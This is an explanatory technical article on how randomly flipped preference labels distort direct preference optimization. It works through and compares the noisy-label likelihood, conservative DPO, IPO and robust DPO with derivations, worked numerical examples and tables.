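# Correcting direct preference optimization for randomly flipped preference labels

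## What is a flipped preference label, and what does it do to DPO?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. An annotator, a person or another model, reads a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one. DPO then adjusts the language model to make the picked responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. Several open models released in 2025, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, went through a DPO stage. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, however, Lambert judges that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

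A flipped preference label records the reverse of what the annotator preferred. This happens when annotators misread a response or press the wrong button. The DPO loss has no term for such mistakes, so training treats a flipped label like a correct one. Some of the resulting errors shrink as the dataset grows, but others stay the same size.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

DPO grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in two stages. In an early version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the agent to maximize that reward. With language models, responses y to a prompt x replace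 the clips, and the model is the "policy", π(y|x), which gives the probability of response y to prompt x.

Getting from choices to rewards takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward of a response, the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ is

p = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give p = 0.5, and a reward advantage of 2.20 gives p = 0.9. The reward difference is the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)).

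The second stage looks for a policy with high reward that stays close to where it started. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is a frozen reference policy, normally the model as it was before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

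Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The distribution on the right maximizes the objective because, up to a constant, the objective equals −β times the KL divergence between π and that distribution, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, got around this by solving the equation for the reward:

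r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

So a policy already contains a reward function, its implicit reward. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is the margin z: β times the log-ratio of trained to reference probability for the response recorded as better, minus the same quantity for the other response. The policy's predicted probability of the recorded label is σ(z), and DPO minimises the negative logarithm of that prediction, averaged over the dataset:

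loss = −log σ(z).

This replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning with one supervised loss. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a positive margin means only that training raised the recorded winner's probability relative to the other response's, compared with the reference policy. The winner may still be the less likely of the two, and training may have made both less likely.

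### The random-flip model

In the simplest model of labelling error, the annotator prefers response A to response B with the Bradley-Terry probability p, and the recorded label is then flipped with probability ε. Flips are independent, and ε is below 1/2 and the same for every pair. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) analysed DPO under this model in *Provably Robust DPO*.

Angluin and Laird proposed the random-flip model for classification in 1988. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) let the flip probability differ between the two classes and proved guarantees for training on such labels. Christiano and colleagues used a version of the model in early RLHF work, assuming a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random. A random answer disagrees with the real preference half the time, so this amounts to ε = 0.05.

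There are two ways for A to end up as the recorded winner. The annotator prefers A and no flip occurs, with probability (1 − ε)p, or the annotator prefers B and a flip occurs, with probability ε(1 − p). The sum is the noisy preference probability:

p̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, then of 1,000 annotators labelling the same pair, 900 prefer A and 100 prefer B. Flips reverse 180 of the labels for A and 20 of the labels for B, so the dataset shows 900 − 180 + 20 = 740 votes for A, and p̃ = 0.74. A flip rate of 0.2 is plausible. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites a concern that more than 25% of the labelling in one popular dataset is noise.

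We restrict ε to values below 1/2 because at exactly 1/2 every pair looks like a coin toss and the labels carry no information. If ε could exceed 1/2, the same records could come from opposite preferences. For example, a flip rate of 0.8 applied to the preference 0.1 also gives p̃ = 0.74. No number of labels can distinguish the two cases, so we have to assume that most labels are right.

Flips are easy to confuse with disagreement, which the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for. If 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B, then 400 of 1,000 clean labels favour B, and none of them is an error. With flips at ε = 0.2, 440 labels favour B, of which 320 are real preferences and 120 are flips. Deleting the minority labels to clean the data would therefore mostly remove real opinions. Such disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) set aside pairs where annotators had only slight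 preferences or called a tie, and still found annotators on opposite sides in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two human-labelled datasets.

Under the Bradley-Terry model that DPO uses, a minority of annotators pick the lower-reward response, and they do so more often when the two responses are close in reward. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes DPO as assuming that every observed preference is completely reliable. The model leaves out an error rate that stays constant even when the responses are far apart. Im and Li define these two kinds of error as separate noise models. One reverses labels with probability ε. The other draws each label with probability σ(reward difference/ω), where a larger ω means more uncertain annotators. A large enough reward difference makes the second kind of error rare for any ω,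 but it does not change ε. Christiano and colleagues likewise justified their 10% by saying that human raters have a constant chance of error that does not vanish for easy comparisons.

With only one label per pair, it is mostly impossible to find the flipped labels and turn them back. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) considers an idealised judge who knows the true reward difference d and initially thinks a flip and an honest label equally likely. The judge's smallest possible error rate is 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 0.4 for a 60/40 pair, barely better than guessing, and 0.1 for a 90/10 pair. Luo and colleagues also show that reward differences somewhat above log n are enough to identify every flip among n labels, but that no method can do so if a fixed share of the pairs have bounded differences. With 10,000 labels, log n corresponds to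 preferences of about 10,000 to 1. Real preference data is nowhere near that lopsided, which is a good reason to correct for flips on average instead of trying to identify each one.

### What plain DPO learns from flipped labels

If labels are unlimited and the policy is flexible enough to set each pair's margin freely, the logistic loss is minimised when each margin equals the log-odds of the recorded preference, a standard result stated by Wills and colleagues. For the pair with p = 0.9, DPO therefore learns a margin of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 from clean labels, but only log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05 when labels are flipped with probability ε = 0.2.

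In the gradient of the loss, each label pushes the policy toward its recorded winner with a weight proportional to σ(−z), the probability that the policy currently gives to the opposite label, so labels that contradict the policy push hardest. At a margin of 2.20 in favour of A, each vote for A has weight 0.1 and each vote for B has weight 0.9. On clean data, the 900 votes for A balance the 100 votes for B, since 900 × 0.1 equals 100 × 0.9. On flipped data, the 740 votes for A push the margin up with a total weight of 74, while the 260 votes for B push it down with a total weight of 234. The margin falls until the two sides balance again at 1.05.

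The loss of strength is uneven. At ε = 0.2:

| Clean preference p | Recorded preference p̃ | Clean log-odds | Log-odds plain DPO learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The 60/40 preference keeps about 59% of its log-odds, and the 99/1 preference keeps 29%. Because strong preferences lose proportionally more than weak ones, no single rescaling of the margins (a different β, for instance) restores all of them. The learned log-odds also cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however much better one response is, because p̃ cannot exceed 1 − ε.

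Uniform flips don't change which response is preferred, because p̃ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2). They therefore do no harm in this limit if the goal is only to rank the two responses. But the policy also depends on the size of the margin. With β = 1, training on clean labels multiplies the reference policy's ratio of A's probability to B's by nine, while training on flipped labels multiplies it by only 2.8, so the policy favors A less strongly than the annotators' preferences warrant.

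DPO can't set each pair's margin freely, because its margins are differences between implicit rewards. The margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Wills and colleagues show that preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly when their log-odds satisfy this condition on every triangle of responses. Flips break the condition. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with log-odds 2.20, so that A beats C with log-odds 4.39 (the sum before rounding). After uniform flips at ε = 0.2, the first two log-odds are each 1.05, but the third is 1.34 instead of their sum. No reward function can reproduce these values, even though the annotators' original preferences were perfectly consistent.

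DPO then fits a compromise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry fitting picks the member of the Bradley-Terry family closest in KL divergence to the recorded preferences. If the data compares the three pairs equally often, the fitted margins are about 0.82, 0.82 and 1.64. These keep the right order, but none equals the clean or noisy log-odds of its own pair. The margin of 1.05 therefore applies to a pair considered alone, and the result that the order is preserved also assumes that each pair gets its own margin. Adding capacity does not help, because the mismatch comes from the Bradley-Terry form of the model.

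### When each pair has only one label

Real datasets rarely have a thousand votes on one pair. A prompt often comes with two responses and a single label, so the observed frequency is 1 or 0, never 0.74. The loss −log σ(z) then has no minimum because it keeps falling as z grows, and a sufficiently flexible policy drives the margin toward infinity in the direction the label favors. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that this overfitting happens whatever the weight on the KL term. For the pair with p = 0.9, the chance that the margin goes to infinity in the wrong direction is 10% with clean labels and 26% with ε = 0.2.

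*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example of where this leads. There are three options, the first with reward 1 and the others with reward 0. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, and options 1 and 3 once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the reward difference between options 1 and 2. Option 3 wins its single comparison with probability 0.27, and when it does, the fitted reward puts it infinitely far above option 1. A policy that maximises this fitted reward picks option 3 every time and gets a true reward of 0. The example contains no flips, so a single correctly recorded preference for the worse option is enough to cause this failure. Flips at ε = 0.2 would raise its probability from 0.27 to 0.36.

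Language models do not usually reach this extreme, because training stops after a limited number of steps, long before any margin becomes infinite. Im and Li base their analysis on this limited training. The model also shares its parameters across prompts, so ten thousand pairs in which one response answers the question and the other dodges it act somewhat like repeated labels on a single pair, and the flips among them partly average out. A real training run probably falls between the two cases, with smaller margins on recurring patterns and memorised labels on pairs that resemble no others. Flips do harm in both cases. In Luo and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the quality of plain DPO fell steadily as the share of flipped labels rose.

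### Error that shrinks and error that stays

More labels fix the memorising problem but don't remove the error that flips cause. If 100 independent annotators label the running example's pair, the recorded share for A is typically within about 0.04 of 0.74, and with 10,000 annotators it is typically within about 0.004. Zhu and colleagues cite the classical theorem behind this: with a fixed pattern of comparisons and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted rewards converge to the true ones. But flipped labels follow p̃, so the share converges to 0.74 instead of 0.9. Averaging over many labels removes the randomness of individual flips but leaves their average effect, a pull toward 1/2, which plain DPO fits.

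The difference matters more once a policy optimises the fitted reward, because the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β). Errors in the reward are therefore exponentiated, and training shifts probability toward whatever the reward overrates. Errors in different directions mostly cancel across pairs that share a feature, but an error tied to the feature itself does not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two such errors alongside ordinary label noise: longer answers look more helpful, and annotators prefer fluent answers that are wrong. Suppose annotators would, on reflection, favour the shorter of two answers 55 to 45, but a bias toward length makes the records favour the longer one 55 to 45. More data would only make the fitted reward favour the longer answer more reliably, and because the bias recurs across prompts, the policy learns to write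 long answers everywhere.

Uniform flips are milder. They bias the strength of every preference but never reverse one, and a single number, ε, describes the whole distortion. Anyone who knows ε can recover the original probability with p = (p̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns 0.74 back into 0.9.

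## What do conservative DPO and the noisy-label likelihood recover?

Recovering p from p̃ by arithmetic takes a good estimate of p̃ for every pair, and a dataset with one label per pair doesn't provide that. An alternative is to put the flips inside the loss and let the policy's shared parameters do the averaging. The policy predicts with probability σ(z) that the annotator really preferred the recorded winner. Allowing for flips, in the same way that p became p̃, the probability of the record itself is (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z). The negative logarithm of this is the noisy-label likelihood:

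loss = −log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)].

At ε = 0, the noisy-label likelihood is the ordinary DPO loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO) is a closely related and better-known correction. With enough data and the right ε, the noisy-label likelihood recovers the clean preference, while cDPO yields a weaker preference than plain DPO does.

### The noisy-label likelihood recovers the clean preference

Suppose many annotators label one pair and the policy can set its margin freely. A logarithmic loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each record matches how often that record occurs. If z is the margin of A over B, the best margin therefore satisfies

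ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z) = p̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p,

and the only solution is σ(z) = p. In the running example, with p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the policy has to predict that 74% of the records favour A. It can only do that with a margin of 2.20, the clean log-odds. Plain DPO stops at 1.05 on the same records.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, proved the general version for classifiers with any number of classes. They call the method forward correction because it passes the model's predictions forward through the noise before comparing them with the labels. Their theorem requires the matrix of flip probabilities to be invertible. With two labels and uniform flips, its determinant is 1 − 2ε, so the condition excludes only ε = 1/2. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, proved the same result for preference data, allowing each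 pair its own flip rate.

The noisy-label likelihood also removes the inconsistency that flips introduced into the triangle of responses. Plain DPO could not fit the recorded log-odds of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34 with any reward function. With the noisy-label likelihood, the rewards only have to fit the clean log-odds of 2.20, 2.20 and 4.39, where the first two sum to the third up to rounding. The flip term accounts for the difference between the clean and recorded log-odds.

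This assumes the policy can represent the clean preferences. If no reward function fits them exactly, DPO on clean labels and the noisy-label likelihood on flipped labels generally give different approximations. The DPO solution is the closest fit to the preferences before flips, while the noisy-label solution is the closest fit after flips.

The result also needs many labels per pair, or many similar pairs, because on small samples the noisy-label likelihood is more prone than plain DPO to infinite margins. The predicted share of recorded labels favoring A cannot exceed 1 − ε, which is 80% in the running example. If A wins 80% or more of the recorded labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the best margin is infinite. With ten labels on the example's pair, this happens about half the time. Plain DPO gives A an infinite margin only if all ten labels favor A, which happens about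 5% of the time.

### In what sense the loss is biased

Chowdhury and colleagues criticise both the noisy-label likelihood and cDPO for introducing bias into the DPO loss, meaning that neither loss, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. This is true of the noisy-label likelihood, but we can infer little from it about the trained policy, because that loss and the clean DPO loss are lowest at the same margin, 2.20. At that margin, the noisy-label likelihood loss averages 0.573 on the flipped labels, and the DPO loss averages 0.325 on the clean labels.

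The log-odds of the predicted record should differ from the log-odds of the predicted preference, because flips make the records less lopsided than the preferences. In the example, the log-odds are 1.05 for the record and 2.20 for the preference. The lower value is used only for comparison with the data, and the policy keeps the margin of 2.20. Chowdhury and colleagues also object to this difference, and Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) repeat the objection in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, calling it a major drawback.

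One advantage of rDPO is that its loss has the correct average at every setting of the parameters, so its large-data minimiser is the same as with clean labels even when the model cannot fit the preferences. Patrini and colleagues describe their result for forward correction as weaker than unbiasedness because it concerns only the minimiser. In their classification experiments, however, forward correction did better than backward correction, the method behind rDPO. They attribute this partly to forward correction not having to invert the noise matrix.

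### Two routes to cDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues obtain cDPO from the noisy-label likelihood with Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)] ≥ (1 − ε) log σ(z) + ε log σ(−z).

Reversing the signs gives an upper bound on the noisy-label likelihood, and that upper bound is the cDPO loss:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z).

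Minimising an upper bound is a good substitute for minimising the original loss only if the bound is reasonably tight. This one is exact when the margin z is 0, where σ(z) and σ(−z) are equal, and gets looser as the margin grows. With ε = 0.2, the noisy-label loss is 0.30 and the bound is 0.54 at a margin of 2.20. At a margin of 10, they are 0.22 and 2.00. The bound therefore penalises confident predictions more heavily than the noisy-label likelihood does, and its minimum is at a margin closer to zero.

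The penalty has a simple form. Since log σ(−z) = log σ(z) − z, the cDPO loss can be rewritten as

loss = −log σ(z) + εz.

So cDPO is DPO plus a charge of ε for every unit of margin in the recorded direction.

The other route is older and doesn't involve an approximation. It uses label smoothing, a standard classification technique that sets the target probability of the labelled class slightly below 1 and gives the remainder to the other classes. Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the original DPO paper, applied it to preferences in a 2023 note on DPO with noisy labels. According to *Marco-o1 v2* (2025), Mitchell assumes that labels flip with a small probability ε and sets the target probability of the recorded preference to 1 − ε. In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) show that the result is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, with targets (1 − ε, ε) in place of (1, 0).

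PyTorch's implementation of the DPO loss has a label-smoothing setting, and any value above zero turns DPO into cDPO.

*Marco-o1 v2* also says that cDPO gives more weight to correct preferences and less to incorrect ones, but the loss doesn't distinguish between them. The extra term εz has the same slope for every label, whether or not the label is correct.

### Why cDPO shrinks preferences twice

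Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, work out where training with smoothed labels settles when data is unlimited. With a constant smoothing rate ε, labels that favour A with probability p lead to a predicted probability of

ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

This is the same formula that turns clean preferences into noisy ones, because smoothing a label has the same average effect on the loss as flipping it with probability ε. On clean labels with p = 0.9, cDPO at ε = 0.2 therefore learns 0.74, as plain DPO does when those labels are flipped with probability 0.2.

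cDPO applies the formula a second time when the labels have been flipped. The recorded labels favour A with a probability of only 0.74, so cDPO's target is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.644, or log-odds of 0.59. Plain DPO would learn this value if 32% of the labels were flipped instead of 20%.

| Clean preference p | Noisy-label likelihood (equal to the clean log-odds) | Plain DPO | cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
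| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.74 |

With more data, cDPO converges more precisely to the values in the last column. If the aim is to recover how strongly annotators prefer one response, cDPO moves the estimate in the wrong direction, and in this limit leaving DPO uncorrected would be better. The result also still depends on the flips, since at the same ε cDPO learns 0.74 from clean labels and 0.644 from labels with random flips. Like plain DPO, cDPO does preserve the order of the two responses.

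The trouble comes from using the same target, 1 − ε, for every label. If a dataset has a separate estimate of p for each pair, for instance from a vote among many annotators, cDPO can use those estimates as targets and will recover them. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that, in this setting, accurate recovery is not always desirable. Its toy problem has 100 actions with rewards that are linear in the action's index, and the training data has two peaks, one of them in a low-reward region. cDPO fits the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy's most likely action is still in the low-reward peak, while plain DPO puts more probability on the high-reward actions. The paper concludes that modelling preferences well and generating good text are different objectives. That is fair, but the result is at least partly due to the choice of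 β, because the toy policy multiplies the data distribution by exp(r), which fixes β at 1, and an accurate reward with a smaller β would also move the probability to the better actions.

### What cDPO does for pairs labelled once

The case for cDPO is much stronger when labels are scarce. For a pair with a single label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin z grows. The cDPO loss has its minimum at σ(z) = 1 − ε, which is a margin of 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Past that point, the gradient changes sign and pushes the margin back down. If the label was flipped, the policy ends up with a margin of 1.39 in the wrong direction under cDPO, instead of the infinite one under DPO.

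Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, explain why this failure is a worse problem for DPO than for older RLHF. The separate reward model in RLHF would also need infinite rewards to fit labels that always agree, but in practice regularisation keeps its rewards finite. This underfitting keeps the policy close to the reference. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

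Their remedy is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Up to a constant factor, the IPO loss is (z − 1/2)², so each label pulls its margin towards 1/2. Asadi and colleagues point out that this too is a form of label smoothing. A margin of 1/2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.62, so IPO trains towards soft labels of 0.62 and 0.38 and measures the error as a squared difference in log-odds. They conclude that the soft labels prevent the runaway margins and that the squared loss is not essential. On a pair labelled once, cDPO with ε = 0.38 stops at the same margin as IPO.

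The two losses differ when a pair has many labels. IPO's margin then averages the recorded preference minus 1/2, which is 0.40 for the clean labels of the running example and 0.24 for the flipped ones. Flips multiply every such margin by 1 − 2ε, so if ε is known, multiplying β by the same number corrects for them. No choice of β does this for DPO. A "conservative" IPO, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* also describes, lowers the target from 1/2 to (1 − 2ε)/2 when every label gets confidence 1 − ε. On flipped labels, it shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk, as cDPO does.

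A finite margin can still require a drastic change in the policy. In Asadi and colleagues' formula, cDPO's target multiplies the reference policy's odds between the two responses by ((1 − ε)/ε)^(1/β). With ε = 0.2, this factor is 4 at β = 1 but about a million at β = 0.1. The target also fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities. In one of their examples, the reference policy gives the winner 0.02 and the loser 0.01, and the target requires the winner to be 20 times as likely as the loser. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.004 and 0.0002, with the rest of the probability going to responses nobody compared.

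Huang and colleagues treat smoothing as a trade-off between bias and variance, which explains why a target that is wrong for a thousand labels can be sensible for one. Without smoothing, the gradient from a single clean label is right on average but varies a lot. With a smoothing rate of 1/2, it doesn't vary at all but carries no information about the preference. They show that the rate with the smallest expected squared error is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 for a 90/10 pair and 0.48 for a 60/40 pair. Some smoothing therefore helps even if no labels are flipped. Repeating the calculation for labels flipped at ε = 0.2 raises the best rate for the 90/10 pair to about 0.31, so even the second round of shrinkage is justified for a single label.

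Huang and colleagues also tested smoothing in simulated logistic regressions with few examples relative to the number of parameters, such as 50 examples and 20 parameters. Smoothing each label at the rate min(p, 1 − p) gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing. However, the simulation set these rates using the true p, which is unknown for real preference data, while cDPO uses a cruder, constant rate. More labels would also have reduced the variance that smoothing reduces, but not the bias that it adds.

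### How hard each label pushes

The three losses also differ in how they handle a label that contradicts what the policy has learned so far. Let q = σ(z) be the probability that the policy gives to the recorded preference. Each label pushes its margin up with a weight equal to a target minus q. The target is 1 for DPO and 1 − ε for cDPO, so the two weights always differ by ε, as Chowdhury and colleagues find.

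For the noisy-label likelihood the target is the probability that the annotator really preferred the recorded winner, worked out by Bayes' rule from the policy's own prediction:

target = (1 − ε)q / [(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)].

Suppose ε = 0.2 and the policy gives a label a probability of 0.05. If the policy is right, annotators prefer the response this label favors in 50 of 1,000 such pairs, and 40 of those labels are not flipped. Annotators prefer the other response in the remaining 950 pairs, and 190 of those labels are flipped. So only 40 of the 230 labels that favor this response are correct, or 17%. The target is 0.17, and the weight is 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12.

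| Probability q of the recorded label | DPO | cDPO | Noisy-label likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.07 |

DPO gives the most weight to the label most likely to be a flip. cDPO gives that label only slightly less weight, and it also lowers the policy's confidence in labels the policy already predicts well. The noisy-label likelihood gives the suspicious label almost no weight. Xu and colleagues derive this weight as a multiple of DPO's and note that the multiple rises with the policy's confidence in the label. They expect this to make training more stable.

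The same weights show why the noisy-label likelihood recovers the clean preference. At a margin of 2.20, each of the 740 recorded votes for A has a weight of 0.073 and each of the 260 votes for B has a weight of 0.208. The total weight is 54 on each side, so the margin stays where it is. Under plain DPO, the totals at this margin are 234 for B and 74 for A, so the margin shrinks.

The discount is only as accurate as the policy's probabilities, though. Suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.05 in the running example, where the right value is 0.9. The discount then treats most of the evidence for A as flips. The average push back towards A is 0.08 per label, compared with 0.69 under plain DPO, so the correction starts out about eight times slower.

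The noisy-label likelihood gives a loss that is not convex. The DPO and cDPO losses never get less steep as a prediction gets more wrong. With ε = 0.2, the noisy-label loss is steepest where the label has a probability of 1/3, and below that it flattens out towards a ceiling of −log ε = 1.61. For one pair with its own margin and many labels, this only slows training, since the average gradient still points in the right direction. When many pairs share parameters, the total loss can have several local minima, and training may stay in a bad one. DPO training at least starts with the policy equal to the reference, so every margin is zero and every label has the same weight, 0.30. The result then depends on whether the policy learns mostly from correct labels in the first few updates.

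Some evidence suggests that the early stage matters. Xu and colleagues train the policy on this loss while a second, small model estimates the flip rates. With 20% of the labels flipped in the HH_Golden dataset, training the small model first gave between 96.8% and 98.6% accuracy at predicting held-out preferences, depending on the training schedule. Without that warm-up, accuracy was between 77% and 85%. Poor early estimates of the flip rates could explain much of this gap, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. If the flip rate were constant and known, no second model would be needed, but training would still assess labels using the policy's own early predictions.

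## How does the unbiased loss cancel random flips?

Robust DPO (rDPO), the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, applies the formula that turned 0.74 back into 0.9, p = (p̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), to each label separately, without using the policy's predictions to judge the label. If a recorded vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, then at ε = 0.2 a vote for A becomes (1 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.33, and a vote for B becomes (0 − 0.2)/0.6 = −0.33. Neither is a valid probability, but their average over the records is 0.74 × 1.33 − 0.26 × 0.33 = 0.9. A policy trained towards these targets therefore learns the clean preference if it has enough labels, but with few labels the impossible targets cause problems.

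### The loss and its average over flips

Write L(z) = −log σ(z) for the DPO loss. The rDPO loss is

loss = [(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)]/(1 − 2ε).

L(−z) is the DPO loss for the opposite label. cDPO adds a share ε of it, while rDPO subtracts that share and then rescales.

To see what flips do to this loss on average, let z be the margin of the response that the annotator really preferred. With probability 1 − ε the record is correct and the loss is the one above. With probability ε the record is reversed, so z and −z trade places. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the numerator

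(1 − ε)²L(z) − ε(1 − ε)L(−z) + ε(1 − ε)L(−z) − ε²L(z).

The two middle terms cancel. Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L(z), the DPO loss on the clean label.

The proof doesn't depend on the logistic form of L or on the policy, so the average rDPO loss and its gradient match those of the clean DPO loss at every setting of the parameters. In the running example, the rDPO loss averaged over the flipped records is the same function of the margin as the DPO loss averaged over clean labels, with a minimum of 0.325 at a margin of 2.20.

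Natarajan and colleagues introduced this construction for classification in 2013, with a separate flip rate for each class, and credit Stempfel and Ralaivola with an earlier version for one loss. The two values of the corrected loss are found by solving two equations, one for each true label. Patrini and colleagues extended the construction to any number of classes by multiplying the list of losses, one per class, by the inverse of the matrix of flip probabilities. They call this backward correction because it goes one step back through the noise. For two labels at ε = 0.2, the entries of the inverse matrix are 1.33 and −0.33, the same numbers as the targets above. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that preference data needs only one flip rate, because swapping the positions of the two responses turns one class into the other.

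Chowdhury and colleagues derive the loss differently. They look for a noisy preference "probability" whose log-odds equal the clean log-odds z, and choose σ(z)^(1−ε)/σ(−z)^ε. The negative logarithm of this, divided by 1 − 2ε, is the rDPO loss. They note that these quantities are not normalised. In the running example, the value for A at the correct margin is 1.46, and the loss there is negative because this value exceeds 1.

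*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "unbiased" in a second sense, to describe a loss that equals the noisy-label likelihood up to a constant. Only the minimiser of this loss is correct.

The correction assumes that ε is known. This is true when someone flips the labels on purpose, as in randomised response, a privacy technique that Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) study in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*. Otherwise, ε must be estimated or tuned.

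### A reward for larger margins

The logistic loss has a property that makes rDPO much simpler than it looks. Because σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z,

L(−z) = L(z) + z.

Reversing a label thus adds exactly z to its loss. For log-linear policies, where the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features minus a normalising term, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, state the same fact about gradients: a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector at every stage of training. Substituting the identity into the rDPO loss gives

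loss = L(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

The rDPO loss is therefore the DPO loss minus a term proportional to the margin in the recorded direction. At ε = 0.2, this term lowers the loss by 0.33 per unit of margin. cDPO also has a linear term, but with the opposite sign, and it raises the loss by 0.2 per unit.

It may seem odd that rewarding larger margins on every label, including the wrong ones, corrects for flips. The reason is clearest if we split the DPO loss into two parts:

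L(z) = [L(z) + L(−z)]/2 − z/2.

The first part is the same whichever response is recorded as preferred, so flips can't affect it. The label affects only the second part, −z/2, and a flip reverses its sign. Averaging over random flips therefore multiplies this part by 1 − 2ε. The rDPO loss keeps the first part unchanged but multiplies the second by the noise factor c = 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.67 at ε = 0.2, and this exactly cancels the shrinkage. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, prove that a whole family of losses splits this way, including the logistic and squared losses. They also show that for a linear model, the labels affect the loss only through a single average vector, so correcting for noise only requires a good estimate of that vector.

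The linear form also shows that rDPO is convex in z. Subtracting a convex function, here εL(−z), can break convexity, but in rDPO it changes only the slope of the DPO loss and leaves the curvature the same. Natarajan and colleagues give the general condition, which is that the original loss must have the same curvature for both labels. For a log-linear policy, the margin is linear in the parameters, so the whole training problem is convex and has no bad local minima, unlike with the noisy-label likelihood. A neural network's margins are not linear in its parameters, so its loss is convex in each margin but not necessarily in the parameters.

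### How the pushes balance

Each label pushes its margin up with weight

σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε),

which is the DPO weight plus a constant. At the correct margin of 2.20 in the running example, each vote for A has weight 0.10 + 0.33 = 0.43 and each vote for B has weight 0.90 + 0.33 = 1.23. The 740 votes for A and the 260 votes for B then push with a total weight of 321 each, so the margin stays where it is.

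Under plain DPO, the totals at this margin are 74 for A and 234 for B. rDPO makes them equal by adding 0.33 to each of the 1,000 votes, which adds 247 to A's side and 87 to B's. A's side gains more because it has more votes. The correction doesn't identify or discount suspicious labels, and it also strengthens the 180 flipped votes for B.

DPO gives heavy weight to labels that contradict the policy. Liang and colleagues consider this risky, and rDPO increases the weight further. A label to which the policy assigns a probability of only 0.05 has a weight of 0.95 under DPO and 1.28 under rDPO.

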